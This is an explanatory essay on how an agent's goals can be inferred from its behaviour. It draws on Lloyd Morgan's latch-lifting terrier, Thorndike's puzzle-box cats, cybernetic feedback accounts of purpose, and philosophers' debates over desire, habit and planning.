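# Inferring an Agent's End in View from Its Behaviour: Trial and Error, Prior Plans and Single Observations

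## What did Lloyd Morgan see at the garden gate?

An end in view is an outcome that an agent, whether an animal, a person or a machine, anticipates or wants and that guides what it does. Inferring that end means working it out from the agent's behaviour. Much behaviour has useful results without an end in view. In *Animal Behaviour*, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan (1900) described the single-celled *Paramecium*, which crowds around clots of bacteria and feeds on them, so it seems to pick out its food. The biologist H. S. Jennings found that it crowds around blotting paper just as readily. Contact with any solid thing slows the beating hairs that drive it through the water, so it stays where it touched. The animal gets fed as a result, but Jennings's observations can be explained without assuming that feeding is its end in view.

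A dog is a harder case, because a dog quite plausibly wants things. The doubt is then about whether it knew the means, the act or series of acts by which an agent reaches an end. The dog may have had a fore-plan, which is a representation of the means that the agent forms before it first carries them out. A representation here is an inner state that stands for the means and that the agent uses in producing behaviour. Or the dog may have found something that worked by accident. The two can look the same to someone who sees only the practised performance. Morgan's usual example was his own fox terrier, Tony, who let himself out of the garden by lifting the latch of the gate.

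### The latch

According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds*, textbook histories usually name Morgan (1852–1936) as the father of modern comparative psychology, the study of mind and behaviour across species. He distrusted the anecdotes of clever animals that Darwin's protégé George Romanes had compiled, and he wanted to know how an animal had come to perform a clever trick. He told Tony's story several times over about thirty years. The fullest version is in his textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, published in 1894 and revised in 1903.

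The gate was iron, with vertical bars five or six inches apart. A low wall topped with similar rails ran on either side. The latch was about a foot above the top of the wall, where the dog could easily get his head under it. When anything lifted the latch, the gate swung open by its own weight.

Tony was interested in the road, where there were cats to worry and other dogs to sniff. On the occasion Morgan describes, Tony ran up and down the wall for three or four minutes, putting his head out between the bars here and there. He had gone out through the gate many times and had had chances to see Morgan lift the latch, but he paid the gate no special attention. Eventually he happened to put his head out beneath the latch, and his head lifted it. He pulled his head back and began to look out somewhere else, and only then noticed the gate swinging open and bolted. Futility Closet's *Using One's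 Head* (2015) reprints an earlier wording of the passage, probably from the 1894 edition, in which Morgan watched all this from a window above the garden.

From then on, Morgan stopped opening the gate when he took Tony out and waited until the dog lifted the latch. Shorter tellings leave this out, but it matters a little because it means Morgan was partly training the dog as well as watching him. Tony gradually poked his head through fewer of the wrong gaps. It took nearly three weeks, and about a dozen outings, before he went straight to the right place and put his head under the latch without fumbling. He kept lifting it the same way, always with the back of his head, for the rest of his life, some five or six years. In *The Animal Mind* (1930), Morgan recalled using a good many biscuits to try to teach him to do it more elegantly with his muzzle, without success.

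The most informative moment is probably when Tony turned away. A dog that lifts a latch in order to open a gate ought to be interested in whether the gate opens. Morgan says only that he was watching at a very early stage of the habit, so he may have missed an earlier lift. This hardly weakens the case, because even if Tony had lifted the latch before, he had not yet learned to expect the gate to open.

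The case raises three easily confused questions: whether Tony had an end in view, whether he knew the means before he first used them, and what an observer would have to see to answer either question. It is possible to hold that the dog had an end in view but did not know the means beforehand, which is roughly the view Morgan eventually reached.

### What Tony wanted

In the 1903 telling, Morgan wrote that the dog, Tony, "naturally wanted to get out into the road", but added a little further on that Tony did not seem to be trying to get out and appeared only to be looking "restlessly and wistfully" at it. Both remarks can be true, because an animal can want an outcome without acting for the sake of it. Similarly, a person kept indoors by rain may want to be outside and stare out of the window without trying to leave. Morgan made the same point when he asked why Tony learned so slowly. He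 wrote that there was very little connection between gazing out into the road and getting out into it, and that at first Tony did not seem to do the one in order to bring about the other.

The first few minutes are therefore a doubtful case of an end in view. Tony's desire for the road may have kept him at the railings, but the 1903 account gives no reason to think it guided his behaviour more specifically than that.

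By 1930 Morgan had changed his view. In *The Animal Mind* he repeated the story much as he had told it in 1900, then offered what he called a more cautious interpretation: Tony did have an end in view, "in some sense of the words", which was to get out into the road, but had not at first discovered the means. Morgan did not base the change on any new observation, since Tony had died by the time of the 1903 edition.

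This version credits the dog with more, but it is the cautious one because it withdraws a denial that Morgan's observations had never supported. He had seen that Tony lacked the means, which did not show that Tony had no end in view. Morgan withdrew a similarly unsupported denial in a neighbouring passage of the same book. He had earlier described sheepdog competitions, in which a dog drives three sheep around posts and into a small fold while a shepherd whistles six or eight different signals, and had said that the whole plan of action lay with the shepherd. He now thought this went too far, because it implied that the dog had no plan in mind. The safer inference was that the dog's plan had to be subordinate to the man's.

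There is still a difficulty with "in some sense". In the same year Morgan (1930), in *Autobiography of C. Lloyd Morgan*, gave a much stricter account, on which having an end in view requires "prospective reference": the agent thinks of a later occasion, separated from the present by a gap in time, and places it on a kind of mental chart. He reserved this for reflective minds and doubted that a dog ever thinks of a future event in that way. What he allowed to less reflective animals was "fore-experience", an expectation that belongs to the present moment. A chick that has pecked two or three times at something nasty stops seizing it, and Morgan supposed that the sight now brings a foretaste with it. (Fore-experience is not a fore-plan. The chick anticipates a taste, and nothing suggests that it has worked out a course of action.)

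If dogs never have prospective reference, Tony cannot have had an end in view in the strict sense. Morgan does not reconcile the two statements. He probably meant something weaker in Tony's case, such as a wanted outcome that directs what the dog is doing now. In that sense, Tony qualifies more easily once he is practised and heads straight for the latch than he did as a novice at the railings.

Habit is a rival explanation even for the practised Tony's behaviour. A habit is an act that a situation triggers because it succeeded there before, whether or not the agent still wants the outcome. A dog might put his head under the latch simply because that is what he does at the gate. Morgan reprinted an experiment by Alexander Hill in which a dog could perform a trick but failed to use it when he smelled food inside a box. Hill had taught a fox terrier, Peter, to open the box by lifting a wooden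 latch with his nose, rewarding him with food but never putting it inside. The trick became a game, and Peter opened the box whenever he found it shut. Hill then sent him to bed without supper and next morning put a hot grilled bone in the box, with nobody in sight. Peter smelled the bone, ducked his head as if to lift the latch, and stopped. He sniffed and pushed at the box, went away, came back and failed again. Later that day he walked up to it and opened it at once. A second test a fortnight later had the same result.

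Hill concluded that Peter knew how to open the box and knew that it held meat, but did not connect the two. That may be right, but Hill also thought that the smell of hot meat had distracted the dog from the latch, and Peter's later success, when the bone was cold, fits that explanation too. The evidence comes from one dog on two mornings, and Hill could not continue because Peter had by then learned to search the box for food.

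### Intelligence and reason

Morgan concluded that Tony had acted intelligently but had not reasoned. Romanes had used the two words interchangeably and, as Fitzpatrick and Goodrich explain, had counted as reason all the learning from experience that makes one member of a species behave differently from another. Morgan used both words more narrowly, dividing what Romanes called reason into intelligence and reason.

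In 1900, Morgan described intelligence as profiting by experience. An animal facing a new difficulty tries different things until one happens to work. Repetition turns the success into a habit, and the animal neither knows nor asks why this act worked and others did not. He called this trial and error, a kind of learning in which an agent produces varied acts and those followed by success become more likely. His simplest illustration was again Tony, whom he once sent after a stick with a heavy knob at one end. The dog first seized it by the middle, which made it lopsided to carry, but within an hour or two he was taking it near the knob. He had in effect found the centre of gravity without any notion of what it was. A "trial" in this sense need not be an attempt. Tony was at least trying to carry the stick, but at the railings his trials were looks at the road, one of which happened to open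 the gate.

For Morgan, to reason is to act on an analysed relation between means and end. The rational agent considers the difficulty, has a reason for each thing it tries, and has "a plan or scheme which he puts into execution". If the scheme fails, the agent looks for the fault in it. This is the closest Morgan comes to the idea of a fore-plan when discussing Tony, and he never uses that word in his accounts of the gate.

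He also allowed that a rational agent may succeed by luck. Unlike other agents, it then looks for the reason the lucky attempt worked and repeats the act for that reason. So although the accident at the gate is strong evidence that Tony had no fore-plan, it leaves open whether he came to see what the latch did at some point in the following three weeks.

Morgan had two kinds of evidence on whether Tony understood the latch. First, Tony learned slowly. If he had grasped after the first escape that lifting the latch frees the gate, he should not have needed a dozen outings. This is fairly persuasive, although it counts more against sudden insight than against gradual understanding. Second, Morgan could not get him to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head. A dog that knew the latch had to go up might use whatever part of himself was handy. But the back of his head worked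 well and he had no reason of his own to change, so this evidence is weak.

Morgan pointed out that an observer who says Tony "perceived how the end in view was to be gained" could mean either of two things. The sight of the gate might have come to suggest a particular act directly, without analysis, or the dog might have formed a general conception of means and applied it to this end. Futility Closet quotes the soliloquy Morgan imagined for the second case, which includes "The latch holds it. I'll lift the latch." Morgan chose the first explanation under the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which forbids explaining an act by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough.

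L. T. Hobhouse, who had run his own animal experiments, objected that the line between reasoning and merely finding out how to do something was arbitrary. People deny that a horse reasons when it learns to lift a latch, but they say that a man reasons when he shows a child how the latch comes out of its catch. A physicist could reply that the man understands nothing unless he sees the principle of the lever, and a metaphysician could challenge the physicist in turn. For Hobhouse, the difference was only in how far the analysis went. Morgan answered that he saw no sign of analysis of any grade in the horse. Hobhouse's own experiments supported him, since Hobhouse had reported that a dog and an elephant knew that they had to push back a bolt but never grasped that this was to get it clear of the staple.

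The two men agreed on most of the facts, and their quarrel was largely over a word. Morgan's scheme still has a gap. An animal might picture itself lifting the latch and the gate opening before it had ever done so, yet have no general conception of means. That would be a fore-plan without reason in Morgan's sense. Tony is not an example, since he turned away from the gate he had just unlatched. But showing that an animal does not analyse is not enough to show that it never plans.

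### One occasion

Morgan's student Edward Shellard sent him a case that superficially resembles Tony's. A Scotch staghound that lived in a yard was often shut out, and it got back in by raising the latch of the yard door. Shellard at first attributed this to thought, but then he looked at how the dog did it. It scratched violently over the whole door from the top downwards until a paw struck the handle and lifted the latch, and the dog's weight pushed the door open. It did this for about three years without getting any better at it.

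Tony's search narrowed until only the successful act was left, but the staghound's never did, because scratching everywhere always worked in the end. Anyone who watched the staghound closely for a few minutes could see that it was not aiming at the latch, unless a paw happened to strike the handle early. After the three weeks, Tony no longer fumbled, so only someone who had been there at the start knew that he ever had.

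Morgan's *Animal Behaviour* gives an example of what an observer can conclude from a brief look. Morgan was sending a terrier through railings after sticks, and one crooked stick kept catching on a rail. The dog pulled with all its strength, by turns at the end, in the middle and near the crook, and finally seized the crook itself and broke it off. A passer-by who had stopped for a couple of minutes remarked, "Clever dog that, sir; he knows where the hitch do lie." Morgan had been there for half an hour or more and had seen the dog try nearly every other way of holding and tugging the stick first.

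He therefore asked people who sent him stories of clever animals to watch, as far as they could, every stage in the development of a trick. In 1930 Morgan wrote that a single observation, however careful and exact, is not enough to interpret a piece of animal behaviour. A visitor who first watched Tony in the fourth week, even with perfect attention, would have seen the dog go to a gate, lift the latch and leave, but not how he had learned to do it.

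## What must be true of an agent for it to have an end in view?

Morgan accepted that Tony had an end in view only "in some sense of the words", and writers differ on what that sense should be. Some define having an end by the pattern of an agent's behaviour, others by the mechanism that steers that behaviour or by what the agent represents. Even in ordinary cases, an agent can have an end under one of these definitions but not under another.

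Suppose a hungry dog is on one side of a long wall and a bowl of food is on the other. The dog can see the bowl through a gap too narrow to squeeze through. A minute later it has gone round the wall and is eating. Was the food its end in view when it set off, and what would make that true?

### Varying the means

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he needs to, whereas the filings' path is fixed and reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar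 of water, and a frog, which explores until it swims down and out under the rim.

James concluded that the mark of mind is the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them. An observer can therefore use a variation-of-means test, which puts an obstacle in the agent's way and checks whether the agent reaches the same result by another route, as the dog at the wall does.

Some things that have no ends, such as rivers, also change course around obstacles. Bertrand Russell (1921) remarked in *The Analysis of Mind* that one might say rivers "desire" the sea, since the water keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a place it could leave only by going uphill. That exception suggests that a detour which takes the agent further from its end for a while is better evidence of an end than a mere change of course. The frog swims down, away from the air it needs, and the dog may have to walk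 away from the bowl to reach the end of the wall, but a river never flows uphill to reach lower ground on the other side.

Even if an agent moves away from a bowl, gets past a wall and then reaches the bowl, this is not conclusive evidence that the bowl was its end in view. A clockwork toy that turns in a random direction whenever it bumps into something will probably get past the wall sooner or later, after moving away from the bowl many times. If touching the bowl switches the toy off, it will seem to have found what it was after, even though the bowl had no influence on its route.

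James knew of living cases that are nearly as awkward for the test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog will often use its left one. Two of the writers James discusses, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere mechanism would not behave like this, because pulling the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Another, Goltz, found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres could often escape from under an inverted glass bell. Either the headless frog's spinal cord can have ends, or the test attributes ends to things that have none. James declined to say whether these writers were right.

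He thought the varied behaviour of an intelligent agent was a sign that "the idea of the yet unrealized end" helps to determine what the agent does. This is a claim about what happens inside the agent, and it is close to the definition of an end in view. The headless frog also varies its behaviour, but it is doubtful that it has such an idea. Variation of means is therefore best read as evidence, of variable quality, that an agent has an end in view, and not as what having one consists in.

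Other philosophers still focused on the outward pattern of behaviour but described it more carefully. Samir Okasha recounts a mid-twentieth-century debate among biologists and philosophers, including R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, about how to understand the apparent goals of living things. The two main terms in that debate were plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same result by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence if it keeps adjusting when something disturbs it. These descriptions are useful, but a thermostat has both properties, so they cover a much wider class than agents with an end in view.

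### Coming to rest

Russell tried to define desire without mentioning ideas. He defined a behaviour-cycle as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. The animal "desires" that result while the cycle continues.

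The dog fits this well. It is restless, sniffs and peers about, goes to where the food is, and after eating may lie down and sleep. Most people would say they infer from the restlessness and sniffing that the dog feels hungry, and then predict that it will keep looking for food. Russell thought the inference about hunger was unnecessary, because an observer can predict what the dog will probably do in the next minute directly from what it did in the last.

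Russell also did not think that a dog needs the thought of food to start looking for it. Birds mate, build a nest, lay eggs, sit on them and feed the young, and Russell found it impossible to believe that a bird doing this for the first time foresees the result. He concluded that it must have an impulse to each act as it comes. He thought hunger works in much the same way. Discomfort pushes the animal into movements that are likely to end the discomfort, and the food only seems to an onlooker to be drawing the animal along. So Russell can say that the dog desires the food, but desire as he defines it is not enough for an end in view, because the food need not figure in anything that guides the dog.

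The definition also has trouble with failure. Suppose there is no way round the wall, and the dog runs up and down until it is exhausted and lies down. Running tends to cause exhaustion, and exhaustion ended the running and brought quiet, so by the definition, the dog desired exhaustion. Russell could answer that tiredness started a new cycle, which interrupted the search for food. That is surely what happened, but the observer then needs a way to tell an interruption from a completion, and it is hard to see how to do that without already knowing what the dog wanted.

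Russell's own treatment of a similar case can be used to repair the account. An animal that falls off a cliff may struggle all the way down and then lie still, which looks like a completed cycle. Russell denied that the animal desired to hit the ground, partly because the motion is purely mechanical and partly because an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it. The second reason also applies to the tired dog. If someone opens a gate the next day and the dog goes straight to the food, instead of running up and down to get tired, then food was the better candidate for its purpose. With this repair, however, one cycle is no longer enough to determine the purpose.

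The account has an advantage over simply asking agents what they want. Russell described a man whose vanity is wounded when his lover jilts him. The man will not admit that he wants revenge, and comes to believe that he needs to travel round the world. He sets off, and travel disappoints him. In the vocabulary used here, travelling was his end in view, because he anticipated it and it guided what he did, but it was not the result that would have settled his original restlessness. Russell added that the false belief creates a secondary but genuine desire to travel. Even in people, then, a purpose in Russell's sense is different from an end in view, and an agent can have both at once, directed at different results.

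### Steering by error

A different approach is to ask what mechanism could keep behaviour on course towards a result. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed feedback. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could get there.

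Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They denied that every machine is purposeful. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement is not directed towards any particular final state. People can fire a gun at random as easily as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is built into the way it works.

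A system has an end in view when it works by negative feedback, which means that the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, and it acts to reduce that gap. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains this with the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788. Two metal balls spin on either side of a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, they fly further apart and work a valve that lets in less steam. When it slows down, they drop and let in more. This keeps the speed roughly constant although the load and the steam pressure vary. All of the causes are present ones, so we can say the engine has a goal without supposing that a future event causes its behaviour.

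Rosenblueth and colleagues had some evidence that voluntary movement works like this too. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, it corrects too hard in the other direction, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. They seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The resemblance suggested to the researchers that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy doesn't prove this, but it does explain why the patients' movements fail in this unusual way.

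Feedback explains less well how the dog gets round the wall. If the dog always acts to reduce the distance between its nose and the bowl, it will go to the gap and stay there, pushing, just as the filings stay against the card. A homing torpedo would do the same at a harbour wall. To get round, the dog has to increase that distance for a while. Rosenblueth and colleagues added prediction for animals such as a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be, but prediction does not solve this problem, because the bowl is not moving. The dog also needs either a habit of trying other directions when progress stops or some grasp of the route, which would let it measure its distance to the bowl along the path and not through the wall.

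Missing goals also pose a difficulty. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some point, though they allowed that the signals might stop early, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement once it has begun. But suppose someone takes the bowl away before the dog first looks, and the dog goes round the wall anyway because there is usually food there. The dog is going for food, but there is no food to send signals. Goals that are merely impossible cause less trouble. If someone sets a thermostat to a temperature that the boiler cannot reach, the heating keeps running and the error can be measured throughout, because the goal is recorded in a setting inside the thermostat. The obvious solution is to suppose that the dog has something comparable, an inner state that stands for food whether or not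 any is there.

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, raised several objections to the essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues. They had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and he noted that a still object among moving ones would then be behaving. This is correct but matters little, since they counted only active behaviour, powered by the object itself, as a candidate for purpose. His objection to their use of "correlation" matters more. They never defined the word, and it ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. A clock that runs down ends up in a definite relationship to everything in the room. To exclude the clock, they had to say that there is no final condition towards which its movement "strives", and striving is what they set out to explain. Taylor also doubted that anyone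 could identify the goal of a lifeless mechanism without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), replied with some exasperation that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in the essay. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and then asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

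A driver trying to kill a particular man and a device built to hit anything upright and moving may not differ in their behaviour during a chase. They differ once they hit a tailor's dummy. The driver will get out, see the mistake and go on looking for the man. The device has done what it was built to do, and only its builder is disappointed. Matching behaviour over one chase therefore leaves open what the end is and whose it is. The example doesn't rule out a machine having an end in view, since someone could build one that checks whom it has hit and resumes the search.

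After Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not offered a view of his own, he said that purposive behaviour depends on the agent's desires and beliefs. He allowed both to be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Allowing tacit beliefs makes the view easier to apply to dogs, but it also makes it unclear how little can be going on inside an agent for its behaviour to still count as purposive.

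### Representing the end

The American philosopher John Dewey used the term "ends-in-view" for consequences that an agent foresees and uses to direct its activity. In his account, the agent revises these ends as it finds out what means it has. A person who sets out to build a house may settle for a smaller one after seeing the builders' quotes. This is a problem for the variation-of-means test, which relies on the end staying constant while the means change. The dog may be going for the bowl, find a ditch full of water at the end of the wall, decide the bowl isn't worth the trouble, and turn back to gnaw an old bone. An observer might then wrongly conclude that it was never going for the bowl.

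Foresight is a demanding requirement for a dog, though, and even more so for a fish. David Papineau, in *Human Minds*, offered a much less demanding account of what it takes to represent an outcome. He started from drives, such as hunger and thirst, which are states whose biological purpose is to make the animal act in ways that help it obtain a specific outcome. Since the purpose of hunger is to get the animal fed, Papineau held that hunger represents food. He added that an animal also represents a means once it is disposed to do a certain act in certain conditions when a certain drive is active, provided that it has this disposition because the act led to the outcome before. The earlier successes may have been the animal's own or its ancestors'.

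This account covers the case of the missing bowl, because hunger has the function of getting the dog fed whether or not there is food behind the wall. It also covers accidents. A hungry dog that chases a butterfly round the wall and happens on the bowl wanted food and got it, but had no disposition to go that way for the sake of food. The account does not show that a hungry animal anticipates eating. Russell's nesting bird can have states whose function is to produce chicks without having any idea of chicks.

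Papineau was mainly interested in what means-end reasoning adds to this simple arrangement. He imagined a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. If a predator appears when there are no apples to hand, a primate with only these two dispositions will not think of shaking a tree, because only hunger makes it do that. In a sense it has both of the facts it needs, but it cannot combine them.

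Papineau then looked for some way of putting facts together that only humans have, and by his own account found none. A dog that has learned that a bell means food will approach when it hears the bell alone, although nobody ever rewarded it for approaching bells. Rats did something more complex in an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that Papineau describes. The rats were hungry but not thirsty when they learned that pressing a lever produced dry pellets and pulling a chain produced sugar solution. When they were later thirsty, they did not at first favour the chain. But once they had drunk the solution while thirsty, even somewhere quite different, they went back to the apparatus and pulled the chain, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst before.

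Dickinson took this as a sign that rats reason with something like sentences, inferring from "the chain gives solution" and "solution quenches thirst" that they should pull the chain. Papineau agreed that the rats make an inference but thought two linked dispositions would be enough to produce it. On his account, the rats first learned to pull the chain when they wanted the solution, then learned to want the solution when thirsty. If he is right, an animal can find a new use for an old act without forming anything that deserves to be called a plan. The rats' behaviour is also not a clear case of a fore-plan because they had pulled the chain before.

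An agent can also learn a means by watching others. Papineau reports a study in which Japanese quail saw another quail peck or step on a treadle, and copied it only if they had also seen it get food for doing so. A follow-up found that the watchers had to be hungry when they watched. Such a quail uses a means it has never tried, but it learned that means by seeing another bird succeed rather than by working it out.

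### Two separate claims

We can now sort the dogs that might come round the wall into types. In the table, "end in view" has its weaker sense of a wanted outcome that guides behaviour, whether or not the agent foresees it, and "past success" includes that of the agent's ancestors and of others it has watched.

| What the agent represents | What happens at the wall | End in view? | Fore-plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
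| Neither end nor means | A clockwork toy bounces about at random and stops when it touches the bowl | No | No |
| The end only | A dog wants the food, tries one place after another and happens on the way round | Yes | No |
| The end, and a means known from past success | A dog wants the food and goes left because going left has worked before | Yes | No |
| The end, and a means worked out beforehand | A dog new to this wall represents the way round before it first takes it | Yes | Yes |

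Three of the four have the same answer about the end, but only one has a fore-plan, so showing that a dog wanted the food does not help show that it planned the route. Morgan came to accept in Tony's case that a dog without a plan may still have an end.

Thermostats and homing torpedoes do not fit clearly into either of the first two rows. A thermostat's setting corresponds to an outcome, and the device uses that setting to produce its behaviour, so on a generous reading the thermostat represents its end. But the householder is the one who wants the room warm. Whether that rules the thermostat out depends on what a word like "wants" requires, and the accounts above disagree about this.

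A dog that runs left round a wall to a bowl of food purely from habit, when it is full and doesn't want the food, looks exactly like a dog that goes left because it wants the food and going left has worked before. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed distinguishing the two by testing whether the action depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result.

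## Does learning by trial and error require a plan, or even an end?

A dog that tries one gap after another until it happens on the way out did not plan its exit, so learning by trial and error can begin without a prior plan. It is less obvious that the dog could become quick and reliable at escaping without ever forming a plan. It is also unclear whether an animal that learns this way must at least want something, or whether success can shape its behaviour even if it has no end in view.

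### The puzzle boxes

Morgan had watched one dog at one gate. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike, a young American psychologist, studied the same kind of learning in many animals, using problems he could repeat and keeping a record from the first trial. He published the results in 1898 and reprinted them in *Animal intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). Like Morgan, he distrusted anecdotes. He wrote that nobody reports the thousands of cats that sit yowling helplessly, but one cat that claws at a doorknob comes to represent the cat mind in all the books.

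Thorndike kept each cat very hungry, shut it in a wooden box with food outside in sight, and timed its escape. A typical box was 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high. In box A, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor near the front, and a string ran from the loop over a pulley to the bolt on the door. If the cat clawed or bit the loop, or rubbed against it in the right way, the bolt came free and a weight pulled the door open. Other boxes had a wooden button to turn, a lever to press or an ordinary thumb latch.

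Most of the cats squeezed at the openings, clawed and bit the bars, and pushed their paws out at anything they could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break. Sooner or later they usually hit the loop or button.

Thorndike timed cat 12's escapes from box A over 24 trials. The cat took 160 seconds the first time, and 30, 90 and 60 seconds the next three times. It averaged about 64 seconds over the first six trials, 20 over the next six, 10 over the next six, and 7 over the last six.

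Thorndike took the gradual decline in escape times as evidence against reasoning, but his more striking argument came from cats that escaped several times and then failed. To get out of the thumb-latch box, a cat had to press the latch and also push the door. All eight cats he tried pressed the latch at some point, five got out, and three learned to escape reliably. Cat 1 escaped six times, once in only 50 seconds, but failed on each of its last four trials, the last of which went on for an hour. If it had worked out the latch during any of its six escapes, it should have been able to use that knowledge later. It could have forgotten, but it would be odd for it to understand the latch and forget it repeatedly.

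Romanes had thought that a cat could open a latched door only by reasoning, since it had to push the door as well as press the latch. The boxes showed that accident and repetition were enough. Morgan had made the same point about Tony, but the boxes provided evidence from several animals and a record of every trial.

Morgan called the boxes "somewhat cramped prisons", although he took the results as confirming his view that animals probably do not reason. The design limits what we can conclude from the results, because some of the boxes gave a cat very little to reason from. In one, the string ran outside where the cat could not see it. Another, box Z, had no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike let some cats out of it whenever they licked themselves and others whenever they scratched themselves, and a cat could not have worked out to do either by thinking about the box. This objection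 is weaker for the wooden button, which directly blocked the door and was within the cat's reach, but the cats scrambled there too.

Panic may also have hidden some of the cats' ability. Cat 13, the oldest, struggled less than most of the others, and Thorndike thought its calmness let it notice what it was doing and learn faster once it had started.

A person might begin in the same way as the cats. The biologist W. E. Agar (1931), in *The Animal Mind and Its Significance for Biology*, imagined shutting a man who knew nothing about mechanical devices in a similar cage. The man would probably pull at everything within reach until the door opened. But then he would look at how the ring worked the door, and he would never have to pull at random again. If he were next put in a cage with a lever, he would start by looking for an indirect way to open the door.

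An agent's first scramble is therefore little evidence of whether it can reason. Its behaviour after its first success is more informative, and the cats mostly went on scrambling, though for less and less time. The experiments show convincingly that a cat can master a latch without working it out, but they are weaker evidence that cats never work anything out.

### The law of effect

Thorndike explained this learning with the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

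In box A, hunger and confinement set off a range of instinctive acts in the cat, such as clawing and squeezing. One of these happens to move the loop. The cat gets out and eats, and the satisfaction strengthens the connection between the sight of the inside of the box and the act that came just before the escape. The other acts bring no satisfaction, so the cat gradually stops doing them in the box. Next time, it is likely to claw the loop a little sooner.

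The connection is between a situation and an act. The food strengthens it but is not part of it, so the cat does not have to think of food, or of getting out, to claw the loop. The act also does not need any sensible relation to the result, which explains how cats could learn to escape box Z by licking themselves. On this account, a well-practised escape is a habit in the sense already given.

After a while, the licking shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue. If Thorndike did not open the door after one of these feeble licks, the cat did not immediately lick again, whereas a cat that had pressed a thumb latch without getting the door open would press it again. He admitted that he did not know why. The repeated pressing looks as if the cat was checking for a result, but the law of effect also predicts it, because the cat was still inside the box and the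 inside of the box triggers the act. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between licking and pressing without some addition.

To apply the law, we also need to know what satisfies an animal. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid, "often doing such things as attain and preserve it". This definition relies on behaviour, not on guesses about feelings. He needed it because he could not equate satisfaction with what is good for the animal, since people find overeating and drunkenness very satisfying. But an animal that does things to attain and preserve a state sounds very much like one with an end. A critic could therefore say that the law of effect assumes that the animal has a purpose and explains only how the animal gets better at achieving it.

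### Persistence and teachableness

The American psychologist Edward Tolman defined purpose by two features of behaviour, persistence and docility (teachableness), according to a review of his 1932 book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*. Cat 12 had both. It kept trying things until the door opened, and over 24 trials it came to open the door sooner. On Tolman's definition, trial and error involves purpose whenever an animal keeps going until it succeeds and learns from its success.

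The definition is clear and an observer can apply it, but it is broad. The review adds that experiments can reveal both features even in *Paramecium*, the single-celled animal that collects around blotting paper as readily as around food. Agar disagreed about the facts. If one end of a trough is uncomfortably hot, *Paramecium* darts about until it happens to reach the cool end, and stays there. He was confident that the same animals would not head for the cool end any more directly in a second session, and he called the evidence for learning in single-celled animals equivocal. If Tolman was right, *Paramecium* has a purpose by his definition, but we still have no reason to think that it anticipates the cool water.

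An animal can also be persistent without being docile. Agar let water mites swim up and down a narrow tube at different temperatures. At 22.5°C they swam about 1.8 metres on average before turning round. At 32°C they turned after 46 centimetres and at 37°C after only 7. They changed what they were doing more often when conditions were worse, which is just the variation that trial and error needs. Yet when he gave a mite a choice between a left arm and a right arm, only one of which led to deeper water, it showed no sign of learning after 800 trials, even with an electric shock for going the wrong way.

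Agar tested a crayfish that learned one task but not another. In the first task, one of two exits was lit and electrified, and after 440 lessons the crayfish had still not learned to use the dark one. Agar then rested it for three days and gave it a new task in the same apparatus, with the shock always on the left. It made five mistakes in its first ten trials, four in the next ten, and three in the remaining sixty. The crayfish presumably had as much reason to avoid the shock in the first task as in the second. Agar suggested that it saw the light but did not see it as part of the problem of getting out. If so, docility depends heavily on what an animal can notice, and an animal's failure to learn is poor evidence that it wants nothing.

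Agar himself tied trial and error to purpose differently. He held that instinctive behaviour strives towards a goal, and that trial and error begins when something blocks the animal's progress. The animal then varies its movements until one brings relief. This fits a hungry cat in a box quite well, but it fits *Paramecium* less easily. *Paramecium* may only be getting away from heat, and moving about until discomfort stops does not require an idea of a better place.

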